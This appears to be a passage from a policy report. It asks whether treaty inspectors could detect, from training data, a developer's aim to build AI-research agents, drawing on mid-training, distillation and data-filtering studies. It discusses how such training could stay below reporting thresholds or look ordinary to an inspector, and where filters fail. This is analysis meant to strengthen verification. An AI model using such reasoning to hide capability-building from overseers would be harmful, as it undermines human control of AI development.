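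*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for software agents, best explains this demand. Most code in a training corpus is finished work. A pull request, the usual way to propose a change to shared software, shows which lines changed but not how the programmer found the right file, what else she read first, or which failed test made her try again. A coding agent has to do all of this in sequence, so a model trained only on finished code lacks examples of the process.

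*daVinci-Dev* tried to supply the process in two ways. It first rebuilt 68.6 billion tokens of approximate trajectories from up to 10 million pull requests. Each trajectory starts with the original problem and the files that changed, followed by the edits in chronological order. A language model wrote a summary and improved the programmers' terse notes to stand in for the agent's reasoning. It then added 3.1 billion tokens from agents that had worked in software environments and received real test results and error messages. After this training and fine-tuning, its best model solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, although the model started from a general base model, not a coding model.

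The first method matters to an inspector because it cheaply turns an archive of finished work into something close to agent data. A laboratory could presumably do the same with its own experiment records.

Singhal and colleagues give the most detailed account of a complete mid-training blend. They trained for up to 500 billion tokens on the following sources.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens available |
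| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests, with linked bug reports where available | 40.8% | 216.9 billion |
| Whole code repositories | 20.0% | 104.1 billion |
| Repeated pretraining data | 20.0% | about 2 trillion |
| Agentic trajectories | 10.0% | 39.4 billion |
| Other long documents | 5.0% | 67.4 billion |
| Edit histories | 3.0% | 16.0 billion |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.5 billion |

The trajectories record more than a million runs and about 30 million tool calls, with an average of somewhat under 39,000 tokens per run. The agents worked on software problems, command-line tasks, web searches and general tool use. They used more than ten scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools), including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In an early sample of 859,176 runs, the most common tools were command shells and file editors. Most runs were short. The model took a single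 turn in 17% of them and more than 100 turns in fewer than 2%.

Singhal and colleagues trained a small model on 100 billion tokens, once with the trajectories and once without, then fine-tuned both versions the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with no mid-training solved 59.7% of the problems, the version without trajectories solved 60.5%, and the version with them solved 63.5%. The researchers ran each comparison once and warn that one or two points may be noise. The difference is more convincing across six scaffolds, where the average rose from 49.9% without trajectories to 59.8% with them. A company that wants customers to be able to use its model with any scaffold therefore has good reason to collect trajectories.

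Counting every token in a trajectory overstates how much text the model learned from directly. The training program computed the loss only on the agent's own turns, and the model read the tool results, which were often long file listings and error logs, only as context. When Singhal and colleagues trained on the tool results too, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by about ten points.

Agent practice continues in reinforcement learning. For *GLM-5*, the developers built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems, along with command-line tasks and difficult web searches. They balanced another part of the reinforcement learning across mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, and the code portion included scientific programming. All of this fits a model that its developers promote for software engineering, but a research agent would need the same practice.

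### Why agent records stay a small share

Even a developer who badly wants an autonomous agent has technical reasons not to fill the corpus with trajectories. Singhal and colleagues keep them to between 10% and 15% of mid-training because too much such data can reduce what the model later gains from reinforcement learning. In *ZGCM-1*, agent records made up 1.5% of the first mid-training stage and 3.3% of the last. If their share of the middle stage was between those figures, they made up about 0.3% of the 4.8 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training together. They made up 3.54% of the fine-tuning examples.

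*ZGCM-1* also tested the order of the fine-tuning data. One version of the model was trained on general examples first and agent examples afterwards, and the other was trained on a mix of both throughout. The mixed version was the better agent. The paper concludes that training on agent data alone degrades an agent, because using tools well depends on general reasoning and on following instructions precisely. Both versions were trained on general data, so the test supports this conclusion only indirectly, but the conclusion is plausible. If it is right, a model secretly intended as a research agent would also need plenty of general data, so a low share of agent examples is poor evidence that a model was not intended as one.

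A high share of specialized data is poor evidence that a model is intended to do research on AI. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a mid-training stage that used mostly synthetic agent records and only a small proportion of general data. This was possible because the base model had already learned from general text. The report also refers to an era of "open-source AI researchers", but these are agents that research any subject by searching the web, reading pages and consulting Google Scholar, and then write reports. A keyword search could easily confuse them with systems that do research on AI.

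### How much of it concerns machine learning

The published categories are least useful for measuring what tasks are about, which is what an inspector would most like to know. Singhal and colleagues sort their repositories by programming language and their trajectories by scaffold, tool and length. They point out that a scaffold label identifies the interface, not the subject of the task. Starting a training run and restarting a web server could both appear in the statistics as calls to a command shell.

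The share of Python gives a rough upper estimate of how much machine-learning research code the repositories contain, since most such code is written in Python. Python accounted for 23.5% of the repository tokens before the researchers raised its weight to 31%. People also use Python for websites, data analysis and other work, so the machine-learning share is probably well below a third. *daVinci-Dev* has a higher proportion of Python, at 41.9 billion of the 68.6 billion rebuilt tokens, but its developers chose Python partly to match SWE-bench Verified. A large share of Python may therefore reflect which benchmark a company wants its model to do well on.

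The amount is unlikely to be negligible either. *daVinci-Dev* draws on the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for shared code, which would ordinarily include PyTorch and TensorFlow, two standard libraries for building neural networks. If 1% of the code in the first training phase of the German–English model concerned machine learning, that would be 34 billion tokens, and 5% would be 169 billion. Both rates are invented, but even the lower one gives more than the 24 billion tokens of fine-tuning that could fall below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. If the true rate is anywhere near this range, containing tens of billions of tokens of machine-learning code would not by itself make a corpus unusual.

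Some data would mislead an inspector who didn't know why the developer had included it. At least 30% of the log data that Singhal and colleagues used comes from supercomputers. These logs come from a public archive and teach agents to read error messages, but an inspector might mistake them for traces of large training runs. Missing data can also mislead. Developers remove the projects in SWE-bench Verified from their training data to keep the test fair. One of those projects is scikit-learn, among the best-known machine-learning libraries, so its absence doesn't indicate whether the developer is interested in machine learning.

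To replace the invented rates with measured ones, someone would have to label a sample of documents by subject. The labels would also have to distinguish a student's image recognition exercise from the code for a large training run, since both are machine learning but only the training run resembles the work of an AI laboratory.

### Coding agents and research agents

*IQuest-Q1* is the closest thing here to a test case. Its developers released the model as a general-purpose command-line agent. They also report that it helps develop its own successors by evaluating its abilities and suggesting improvements under human supervision, which they call a practical pathway towards recursive self-improvement. They trained it first on web pages, public code, books, papers and news, then on question-and-answer pairs and agentic trajectories. To produce the trajectories, they ran an agent on more than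 a million executable software tasks. This training data is consistent with a commercial coding agent, but evidently it was also enough for a model that takes some part in AI research. It is unclear how large that part is, because the developers still supervise the process.

*ZGCM-1* illustrates a different difficulty, which is that an inspector could read all of a model's training data and learn nothing about how far the laboratory had automated its own work. ZGCM-1's developers had agents do much of the data processing, experimentation and evaluation involved in building it. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in running and monitoring experiments than in designing architectures or learning algorithms. Those agents must have relied largely on other models, since ZGCM-1 did not yet exist.

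The published reports also limit how much a large share of agent data could ever prove. The reports on DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Muse Glimmer, A.X K2, IQuest-Q1 and ZGCM-1 all describe agentic data in training before the fine-tuning stage. They are not a random sample, because developers who advertise agents are likelier to write about agent data. But suppose that 90% of comparable developers without the aim $A$ of automating AI research have this feature $F$. No probability exceeds one, so

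$$\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid \text{not } A)} \le \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.11.$$

An inspector who was 30% suspicious before finding agent data could not reasonably be more than 32% suspicious afterward. The 32% limit already assumes that every secret project uses agent data, so it holds even though nobody knows what those projects train on.

A feature can raise the estimate more if fewer ordinary developers have it. If half of ordinary coding developers had a training stage with more than 40% code, the ratio could be at most 2 and the estimate at most 46%, and only if every developer with the aim had such a stage. A ratio of 10 requires a feature that at most one in ten ordinary developers has. Large shares of code, papers or trajectories are very unlikely to be that rare among companies that sell coding agents.

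## What data trains a model to do AI research

Several research teams have published models trained specifically for machine-learning engineering, the part of AI research that is easiest to turn into scored exercises. Their training sets are the closest public equivalent of what an inspector would look for. The sets consist of tasks that a computer can run, records of agents working on those tasks, and the result of each attempt. Because the teams are open about their aim, the sets show what such data looks like undisguised.

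### What papers and repositories leave out

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) argues that published papers and code are poor material for training research agents because they contain only final outcomes and omit the failed experiments, debugging and gradual reasoning that led to them.

*Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a crashed program that is a small example of the missing material. An agent wrote the program to detect brain tumours in MRI scans. It crashed in under 12 seconds because it passed a setting called label smoothing to a function that does not accept it. The sandbox, an isolated environment for running such programs, returned no score, but it did return the error type and the number of the faulty line. A model trained on records like this can learn what the error message means and what to change. If the agent had fixed the program and put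 it in a public repository, the repository would contain the correct line and no trace of the mistake.

daVinci-Dev reconstructs the missing steps of finished work from pull requests. This is harder to do for experiments, because a language model can invent a plausible order for a programmer's file edits but can't reliably predict the accuracy that a discarded design would have reached. That figure has to come from the original log or from running the experiment again.

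### Tasks, teachers and filters

The public projects run new experiments. Each project starts with a set of executable tasks, and a task contains a description, data, hidden answers and a scoring program. The agent writes code that trains a small model, the sandbox runs the code, and the scoring program compares the model's predictions with the hidden answers.

Yang and colleagues assembled 5,758 such tasks. They picked 156 by hand from existing papers and benchmarks, and used software to convert the rest from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions and datasets. About 87% of all the tasks require classification (sorting examples into categories) or regression (predicting a number).

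Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 invent the tasks. It proposed 1,000 research topics, and 914 passed a check for a suitable dataset. GPT-5 then wrote starting code and a scoring program for each of those, tried to run them, and repaired or rewrote whatever crashed. This left 555 working tasks. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times. It beat the starting code at least once on 360 tasks and never produced a valid solution on 72.

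*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converted 154 Kaggle competitions into tasks, took another 134 tasks from an existing collection, and built scientific tasks from 164 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Finished papers are useful because they provide a problem and a published result to beat, while an agent working on the task supplies the research process that the paper leaves out.

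In all three projects, a capable "teacher" model worked through the tasks, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the recorded trajectories, a form of distillation. They discarded many of the trajectories. Cai and colleagues, for example, kept 17,000 of about 34,000. They compared three ways of selecting trajectories and got the best results by keeping only runs that improved on the starting code.

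Du and colleagues kept a machine-learning run only if its best submission reached a relative standing of at least 0.4 on the competition's leaderboard, where 1 is the top. They also cut off the end of a run if its submissions got worse after the peak. Suppose an agent's four submissions reach standings of 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average after the peak is 0.65, which is 19% below 0.8. They allowed a drop of only 5%, so they would keep the weak first submission but end the record shortly after the second.

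Failed attempts therefore remain in the data mostly as parts of runs that ended well. Yang and colleagues applied this principle to individual steps, using a second language model to read each sequence of repairs and keep only the steps that the final solution depended on. This removed blind retries. Their 26,259 training examples comprise 19,436 first drafts, 4,340 repairs, 1,741 improvements and 742 combinations of two earlier programs. An inspector searching such a set for abandoned experiments might find few, even though the set teaches a model how to recover from errors.

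### MLExpert

MLExpert is a model with 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Du and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it in three stages. The first stage used general coding and tool-use trajectories. The second used 636 teacher trajectories, 412 from machine-learning tasks and 224 from scientific ones. The third was reinforcement learning on machine-learning tasks.

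They tested the model after each stage on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. The model had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, and it succeeded if its final submission would have won at least a bronze medal. Three rounds of testing gave 66 attempts in all.

| Training completed | Medal rate | Medals in 66 attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
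| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 37.9% | 25 | 5.5 |
| General agent data | 47.0% | 31 | 1.5 |
| Machine-learning and scientific trajectories | 62.1% | 41 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.7% | 48 | 2.6 |

The second stage brought the largest gain, about 15 points, or roughly seven times its standard error. The nine-point gain from general data is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be partly luck. Du and colleagues did not report a version trained on an equal amount of extra general data, so it is unclear how much of the 15 points came from the subject of the trajectories. The improvement does not depend on their own scaffold, since with Claude Code the base model won medals in 42.4% of attempts and the finished model in 69.7%.

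Reinforcement learning added almost 11 points without a corpus of examples. Du and colleagues grouped everything the model did between one experimental result and the next, and gave the whole group a reward

$$R = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if the model's code failed to run,} \\ -0.6 & \text{if it ran but gave nothing to score,} \\ -0.4 + T & \text{for a valid submission below medal standard,} \\ 1.0 + T & \text{for a bronze or silver medal,} \\ 2.0 + T & \text{for a gold medal,} \end{cases}$$

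where $T$ is 0.2 if the score improved on the previous valid one, −0.2 if it fell and 0 otherwise.

Much larger general models did about as well. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each won medals in 72.7% of the competitions, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 77.3%. Du and colleagues ran each of these models only once with their scaffold, so the difference between the two scores is a single competition. The developers of these three models have not disclosed their training data and may have used far more machine-learning trajectories than Du and colleagues did, so the scores don't show that a large enough general model needs no special data.

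### Two other projects

Yang and colleagues started from the same Alibaba model but used different tasks and teachers. They gave the model 12 hours per competition on a much weaker graphics processor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised its medal rate on the same benchmark from 39.4% to 60.6%. The agreement between two separately built training sets makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. A second, slightly smaller model improved by a similar amount, from 34.9% to 53.0%.

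They then raised the score to 71.2% without changing the weights, by improving the search program that decides which solutions the model should work on next. The improved program ran searches in parallel and supplied general lessons from other public competitions. With an older search program, the same weights scored 53.0%. Some of a research agent's ability can therefore come from ordinary software outside the model, and inspecting the training data wouldn't reveal that part.

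The training method also matters. Du and colleagues tried two more conventional forms of reinforcement learning on the same tasks, starting from the same fine-tuned model. These reached 56.1% and 60.6%, both below the 62.1% the model scored before reinforcement learning. Two developers with identical task files could therefore produce models that differ by more than 15 points.

Cai and colleagues trained smaller models, also from Alibaba, on their 17,000 trajectories. They tested the models on two benchmarks, MLAgentBench and MLGym, which has 13 tasks including image recognition, simple games and language modelling.

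| Weights | MLGym before | MLGym after | Relative gain | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 0.911 | 0.963 | 5.7% | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 | 9.1% | 0.044 | 0.215 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 | 5.9% | 0.126 | 0.420 |

These are averages over three evaluation runs, which varied a good deal. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the MLGym gains were 4.4% for the middle model and 4.0% for the largest. Much of the benefit seems to be reliability, since the trained models reached a valid solution more often than the untrained ones, which tended to get stuck repeating edits that didn't work.

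A developer might not have access to a teacher as strong as GPT-5, so Cai and colleagues also generated trajectories with Qwen3-32B, a weaker model whose weights are public. Of about 6,000 trajectories, 2,100 passed the filter. Training on these raised the average MLGym score by 3.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The result for the larger model is more convincing because its score improved in all three evaluation runs. The smaller model's score improved clearly in one run, barely changed in another and fell in the third. GPT-5 had still written and checked the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could do without a strong model altogether.

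### A few parts per million

The second stage of MLExpert's training used about 302 million tokens, and the model went through them eight times. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, cite a reported 36 trillion tokens of pretraining for Qwen3, an earlier generation of Alibaba's models. Against that total, the share is

$$\frac{3.02 \times 10^{8}}{3.6 \times 10^{13}} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{-6},$$

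or about 8 parts per million. Counting all eight passes raises it to about 67 parts per million.

The 36 trillion figure is only for scale and is not a known total for Qwen3.6, the model that MLExpert is built on. If Qwen3.6 was trained on twice as much text, the shares are 4 and 34 parts per million. The 302 million tokens include the tool results that the model read only as context, but exclude the general trajectories of the first stage and everything the model wrote during reinforcement learning.

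The other two training sets are similar in size. Yang and colleagues report median lengths of 8,407 tokens for complete solutions and 14,051 for individual steps, which suggests a total of very roughly 270 million. Their limit of 32,768 tokens per example caps the total at 860 million. Cai and colleagues used the same limit, so their 17,000 trajectories contain at most about 560 million. No set reaches a billion tokens, and a random sample of a full pretraining corpus would need to be very large to contain any of this material.

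Machine-learning records make up 4,961 of the 5,539 records in MLExpert's second stage, or about 90%, so anyone who looked at that stage's data would easily see its purpose. Only 65% of the stage's trajectories are machine-learning runs, but the researchers split them into many more pieces than the scientific ones. But a rule that capped machine-learning trajectories at 1% of all training tokens would allow about 150 times as much as MLExpert used, even counting every repeat.

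A compute limit would be no better at catching this stage. At six operations per active weight per token, eight passes cost about

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. That is less than a two-hundredth of the $10^{22}$ at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require approval. The rule of thumb leaves out the extra cost of very long texts, which could multiply the figure several times, but there is plenty of room for that. Reinforcement learning would come on top.

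### What the benchmarks leave out

Winning a Kaggle medal is a narrow test of AI research because someone else has already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to measure success. The competition mainly tests three of the six phases into which OpenAI divides its research: building the code, running the training and analysing the results. The agent designs its own experiments within the given problem, but it doesn't decide what is worth studying or persuade colleagues that a result is real.

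A competition entry also trains at a much smaller scale, on one graphics processor within hours. Developing a frontier language model involves runs on thousands of processors, where a mistake can waste weeks of work and a promising result from a small model may disappear on a large one. Training on 12-hour tasks doesn't teach an agent to judge when a small experiment is reliable enough to justify a large run.

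Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their agent learns from the score of a finished program, which measures how well the program works but not whether the idea behind it deserves more computing power. Their tasks also cover only a limited part of AI development and largely leave out improving language models. Cai and colleagues likewise say their training teaches execution and refinement but does not directly reward novelty.

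A few tests come closer to a laboratory's work. Cai and colleagues gave their models the training script of a small language model and asked for better settings. They report that, on the first attempt, their models found settings that improved on the baselines by 5% on a measure of how well the small model predicts text.

MLExpert provides a modest example of one AI system improving another. Du and colleagues had it write a program that calls a fixed, much weaker model several times to solve problems from an American mathematics competition. On competition years not used in development, the weaker model scored 43.7% with MLExpert's program and 23.3% with one written by the base model.

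They also tested the model on 12 tasks in which it had to produce a better component for a fixed research pipeline. The average score rose from 0.32 to 0.43, but four of the tasks account for 87% of the gain. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.39 on a task about generating text with a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in stages, but hardly changed on a task about compressing a trained model's weights.

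*Argus* (2026), a report on a system that runs long research projects with several cooperating agents, says that agents improve readily when every attempt quickly returns a score. In much real research, however, the goal is unclear at the start, and finding the right measurement is part of the problem. *Argus* compares a system trained only on scores to a student who can answer only exam questions. The models described here would share that limit, and a developer with more ambitious aims would want to add examples of research in which the goal and the measurement have to be worked out.

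### A laboratory's own records

An AI laboratory can also train a model on records of its own research, including experiment logs, successive versions of its training code, and discussions of why it stopped one line of work and continued another. These records would teach the judgement that competitions leave out. They also contain the results of failed experiments, which nobody can recover from published papers and many of which would be too expensive to repeat.

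Such records would also be much stronger evidence than anything in the three public training sets. A company that sells a data-science assistant has a good reason to train on Kaggle tasks. The three sets are also weaker evidence because they are public. FrontisAI's *Frontis-MA1-35B*, the model's download page, links to the tasks and training traces, so another developer may have them only because it collects every agent dataset it can find, whereas no outsider could get a laboratory's internal logs that way.

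Internal logs are also a signature because they are more likely to appear in the training data of a model meant for internal use. A model sold to the public may reveal what it learned in training, so a company that trained one on its own research secrets would risk giving them to its competitors. However, a model meant for internal use could also be a coding assistant that helps the laboratory's engineers find their way around its software. Such an assistant would benefit from the same training code and many of the same logs, but it might never run an experiment unsupervised.

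Some details would help an inspector judge whether the data was meant to train an assistant or an automated researcher. The code and its documentation would be most useful for training an assistant, while a developer building an automated researcher would want complete sequences from a question to a decision, including unsuccessful experiments, and tasks that reward the model for improving a language model's training. Finding those tasks alongside the logs would probably be considerably more suspicious than finding either alone.

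None of the three projects built its training set from a laboratory's private research history. *Argus* comes closer, because its agents keep a structured record of what they tried, measured, reviewed and abandoned, and the team describes these records as a corpus for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Six paper-writing projects produced records of 254 assignments, 286 revisions demanded by a reviewing agent and 16 returns to an earlier stage. In one project, the system returned to an earlier stage seven times and turned a failed search for a new method into a study of negative results. The records contain those steps as well as the final study.

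The weights of the models that *Argus* used stayed fixed throughout, so this is a stated plan and not a case of a laboratory training on its own logs. It is weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. The plan does suggest that such data is becoming easier to collect, because agents already record their experiments as trajectories, while someone has to gather human researchers' notes and rewrite them in that form.

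The signature could eventually become less useful. A company whose engineers use agents all day accumulates trajectories about its own models as a by-product and may add them to its general agent data without much thought. The training data of ordinary products would then contain internal research records, and an inspector would need to know how many there were and whether anyone had deliberately selected them.

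## Whether other data can produce the same ability

A developer could hand over a corpus with no experiment logs or machine-learning trajectories and still have a model that does AI research, if the model can learn the ability from other material. To test ideas of this kind, some researchers remove a subject from the training data and measure what the model loses, while others add one kind of data and measure what else improves. The removal experiments are the more direct test, but they deal with biology, medicine and weapons, which are much easier to separate from the rest of a corpus than machine learning is.

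### Knowledge and skill

An AI researcher relies on both information and skill. The information includes which settings a library function accepts, which designs become unstable in large models and how last month's failed run ended. A model can't deduce most of this from general principles, so it has to get it from its training data or prompt, or by running the experiment itself. The skills include reading an error message properly, changing one thing at a time and distrusting a result that looks too good. People learn these habits from repairing web servers or from chemistry practicals, and a model might too.

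The agent whose tumour detector crashed needed to know a fact about one library's function and how to trace an error to its source, a skill it would learn from any programming job.

Even for knowledge, very little data may be enough. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. An inspector who correctly reported that the corpus had no French documents would have been wrong to conclude that the model knew no French.

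### What models lose when researchers remove data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens, and varied how they filtered out biology relevant to weapons. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. A milder version passed the flagged mid-training documents to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them.

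The researchers trained the unfiltered model until it answered half the questions on a public four-choice test of the subject correctly. They also gave the models a version of the test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, instead of having it pick a letter. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

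O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 steps. The models showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not much for a determined adversary, but they suspect that an adversary would run out of good text before running out of computing power. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

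The second stage of MLExpert's training used about the same number of tokens, though in eight passes, and the model's medal rate rose by 15 points. The two results are compatible if MLExpert's base model already contained most of the knowledge it needed and the trajectories mainly trained it to use that knowledge. In that case, the ability would have come largely from the ordinary corpus, with the distinctive data a small addition at the end.

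Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data while trying to keep biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their best filter worked on single tokens, so it could delete a medical phrase and leave the rest of the page. They measured the loss of medical ability as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles equally well. For the largest model, token filtering gave a slowdown of about 7,000, compared with only about 30 for filtering whole documents.

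A factor of 7,000 is less drastic than it sounds. These models get training text in proportion to their size, so the computation grows with the square of the number of weights. The filtered model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{9}}{\sqrt{7000}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{7}$$

weights, or 22 million. (This is an extrapolation, since the smallest model they trained was nearly three times that size.) With document filtering the equivalent is about 330 million. A model of 22 million weights knows next to nothing about medicine, and the filtered model duly scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions. Its biology got slightly worse, and other subjects were unaffected.

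The medical knowledge was also fairly hard to restore. To match the unfiltered model, the largest model trained with the tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical text as a model of the same size whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. But larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the size of their original training run, so filtering may be less of an obstacle in a frontier model.

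Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on a four-choice test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33,$$

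or a third of what the model knew beyond chance. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, so the result says more about whether the filter did harm elsewhere (apparently not) than about how ignorant a strong model can be made. The team left open how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning would bring back.

### Whether research can be filtered out like virology

The success of these filters depended on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small subset of documents. They contrast these facts with propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text, which don't require precise knowledge and which filtering doesn't reliably prevent. Research ability doesn't fit neatly into either group. Parts of it require precise knowledge, but the habit of testing and revising an idea appears wherever people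 write down how they fixed something.

Anyone filtering out machine learning would also have to decide what counts as machine learning. Rathi and Radford could remove medicine with little harm to biology, but a filter strict enough to remove every lesson in debugging a numerical program would remove a lot of ordinary code too. When they made their filters more aggressive, the models got worse at everything. Their classifier also disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding a few more errors made the filter much less effective.

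A deeper problem is that a classifier looks for documents *about* a subject, while the developer wants to remove documents that *improve* the model at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this difference, and Chen and colleagues may have found an example of it at Anthropic. They took the classifier that was best at recognising dangerous documents in a prepared test and added it as a second check on their filter. With it added, filtering slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real ones.

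A model can also do without knowledge that it can look up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. Machine-learning papers and software manuals are mostly free online, and a coding agent often has a search tool. Leaving these documents out of the training data would therefore reduce the agent's ability less than the closed-book results suggest, though searching can't supply a laboratory's unpublished results.

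The effect of filtering may also depend on a model's size, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

None of the three teams removed machine-learning material from the pretraining data. The obvious experiment would be to pretrain two models on the same text, mathematics and general code, with machine-learning material added for only one, then fine-tune both on the same few hundred million tokens of trajectories and enter them in the same competitions. Machine-learning data in pretraining would be unnecessary if the model trained without it matched the other, and necessary if it did worse. Even the second result might not help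 an inspector, because nearly every developer's corpus already contains popular machine-learning libraries and tutorials. The second premise helps to clear a developer only if ordinary developers lack the necessary material.

### What models gain when researchers add data

Evidence for transfer between subjects comes mostly from computer code. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion weights with and without code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%.

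Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found a more mixed pattern in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* In one series they kept the total amount of data constant, so code replaced text. In the other they kept the amount of text constant and added code, because code that replaces text might appear harmful only because there is less text. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with a structured answer, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world.

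This roughly fits the idea that procedures transfer between subjects but facts don't. MLExpert's nine-point gain from general agent data fits it too, though the gain may be partly luck. However, the code studies used small models and short test questions, so they don't measure how well a model would run a week of experiments.

A mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the proportions of its training data, and it can put a number on substitution. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed

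$$L(r) = c + k \exp\Big(\sum_j t_j r_j\Big),$$

where $L$ is the loss on some chosen kind of text, $r_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the mixture, and researchers fit $c$, $k$ and the coefficients $t_j$ to the results of small training runs. A negative $t_j$ means that domain $j$ helps. Ye and colleagues used the law to choose a mixture for a model with a billion weights, which then did as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the standard mixture.

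Suppose $L$ measures how badly a model predicts accounts of machine-learning experiments. Using invented numbers, let $c = 1.5$ and $k = 1$, and let the coefficients be 0 for ordinary text, −1 for general code and −5 for machine-learning material.

| Ordinary text | General code | Machine-learning material | Exponent | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | −0.2 | 2.32 |
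| 78% | 20% | 2% | −0.3 | 2.24 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | −0.3 | 2.24 |

Raising the share of general code in the training data by ten percentage points improves the ability as much as raising the share of machine-learning material by two. A company that added code to please programmers would get this improvement without intending to, and an inspector who counted only machine-learning documents would miss it.

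If the coefficient of general code is instead −0.1, adding 2% machine-learning material to a mixture with 20% code moves the exponent from −0.02 to −0.12. Code alone could not match this, because the mixture would have to be 120% code. The second premise amounts to the claim that the real coefficients follow this pattern, with those for ordinary data close to zero and the one for the distinctive material far below them. Someone could test this by fitting the law with machine-learning material as a separate domain.

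The result would still need careful interpretation. The survey of data mixing by Chen and colleagues (a different team from Anthropic's) lists poor transfer between models, domains and evaluation texts among the field's main problems. Methods that tune the mixture on a small model rely on its ranking of mixtures holding for the large one. The law predicts loss, and a model can get better at predicting the text of an experiment report without getting better at experiments. Because the formula is smooth, it can't represent the effect of material that is indispensable in tiny amounts, such as the one document that records why a large run failed.

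### Ordinary substitutes

General programming data is the strongest candidate for a substitute, since most daily work in machine-learning engineering is programming. Mathematics data should help with analysis and reading papers, but it teaches little about dealing with crashed jobs. Agent work in other sciences may be closer to research than either. An agent that fits a neural network to protein measurements has to form a guess, write training code, look at disappointing results and decide what to try next. An inspector could classify the record of that work as biology, even though it also teaches machine-learning engineering. MLExpert's second stage combined trajectories of both kinds, so its gain can't show how much each contributed.

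Synthetic rewriting changes the form of data more than its substance. A language model can turn a paper into questions and answers or a textbook chapter, but a model trained on the result can learn only what was in the source and what the rewriting model added from its own training. A strong rewriting model can add a lot, and the machine-learning knowledge it adds comes from another developer's training corpus.

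Distillation shows more clearly that other data can produce the same ability. Cai and colleagues could train research agents on GPT-5's trajectories without the data that had made GPT-5 capable. An inspector could still recognise those trajectories as AI research, so distillation weakens the second premise less than it might seem to. But it does mean that a laboratory no longer needs a research history of its own.

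However, a student model doesn't necessarily acquire every ability its teacher had. Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed an unwanted ability in a model and then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs. The new model performed like one that had seen only harmless data, so it seems to have learned the behavior shown in those outputs without the suppressed ability.

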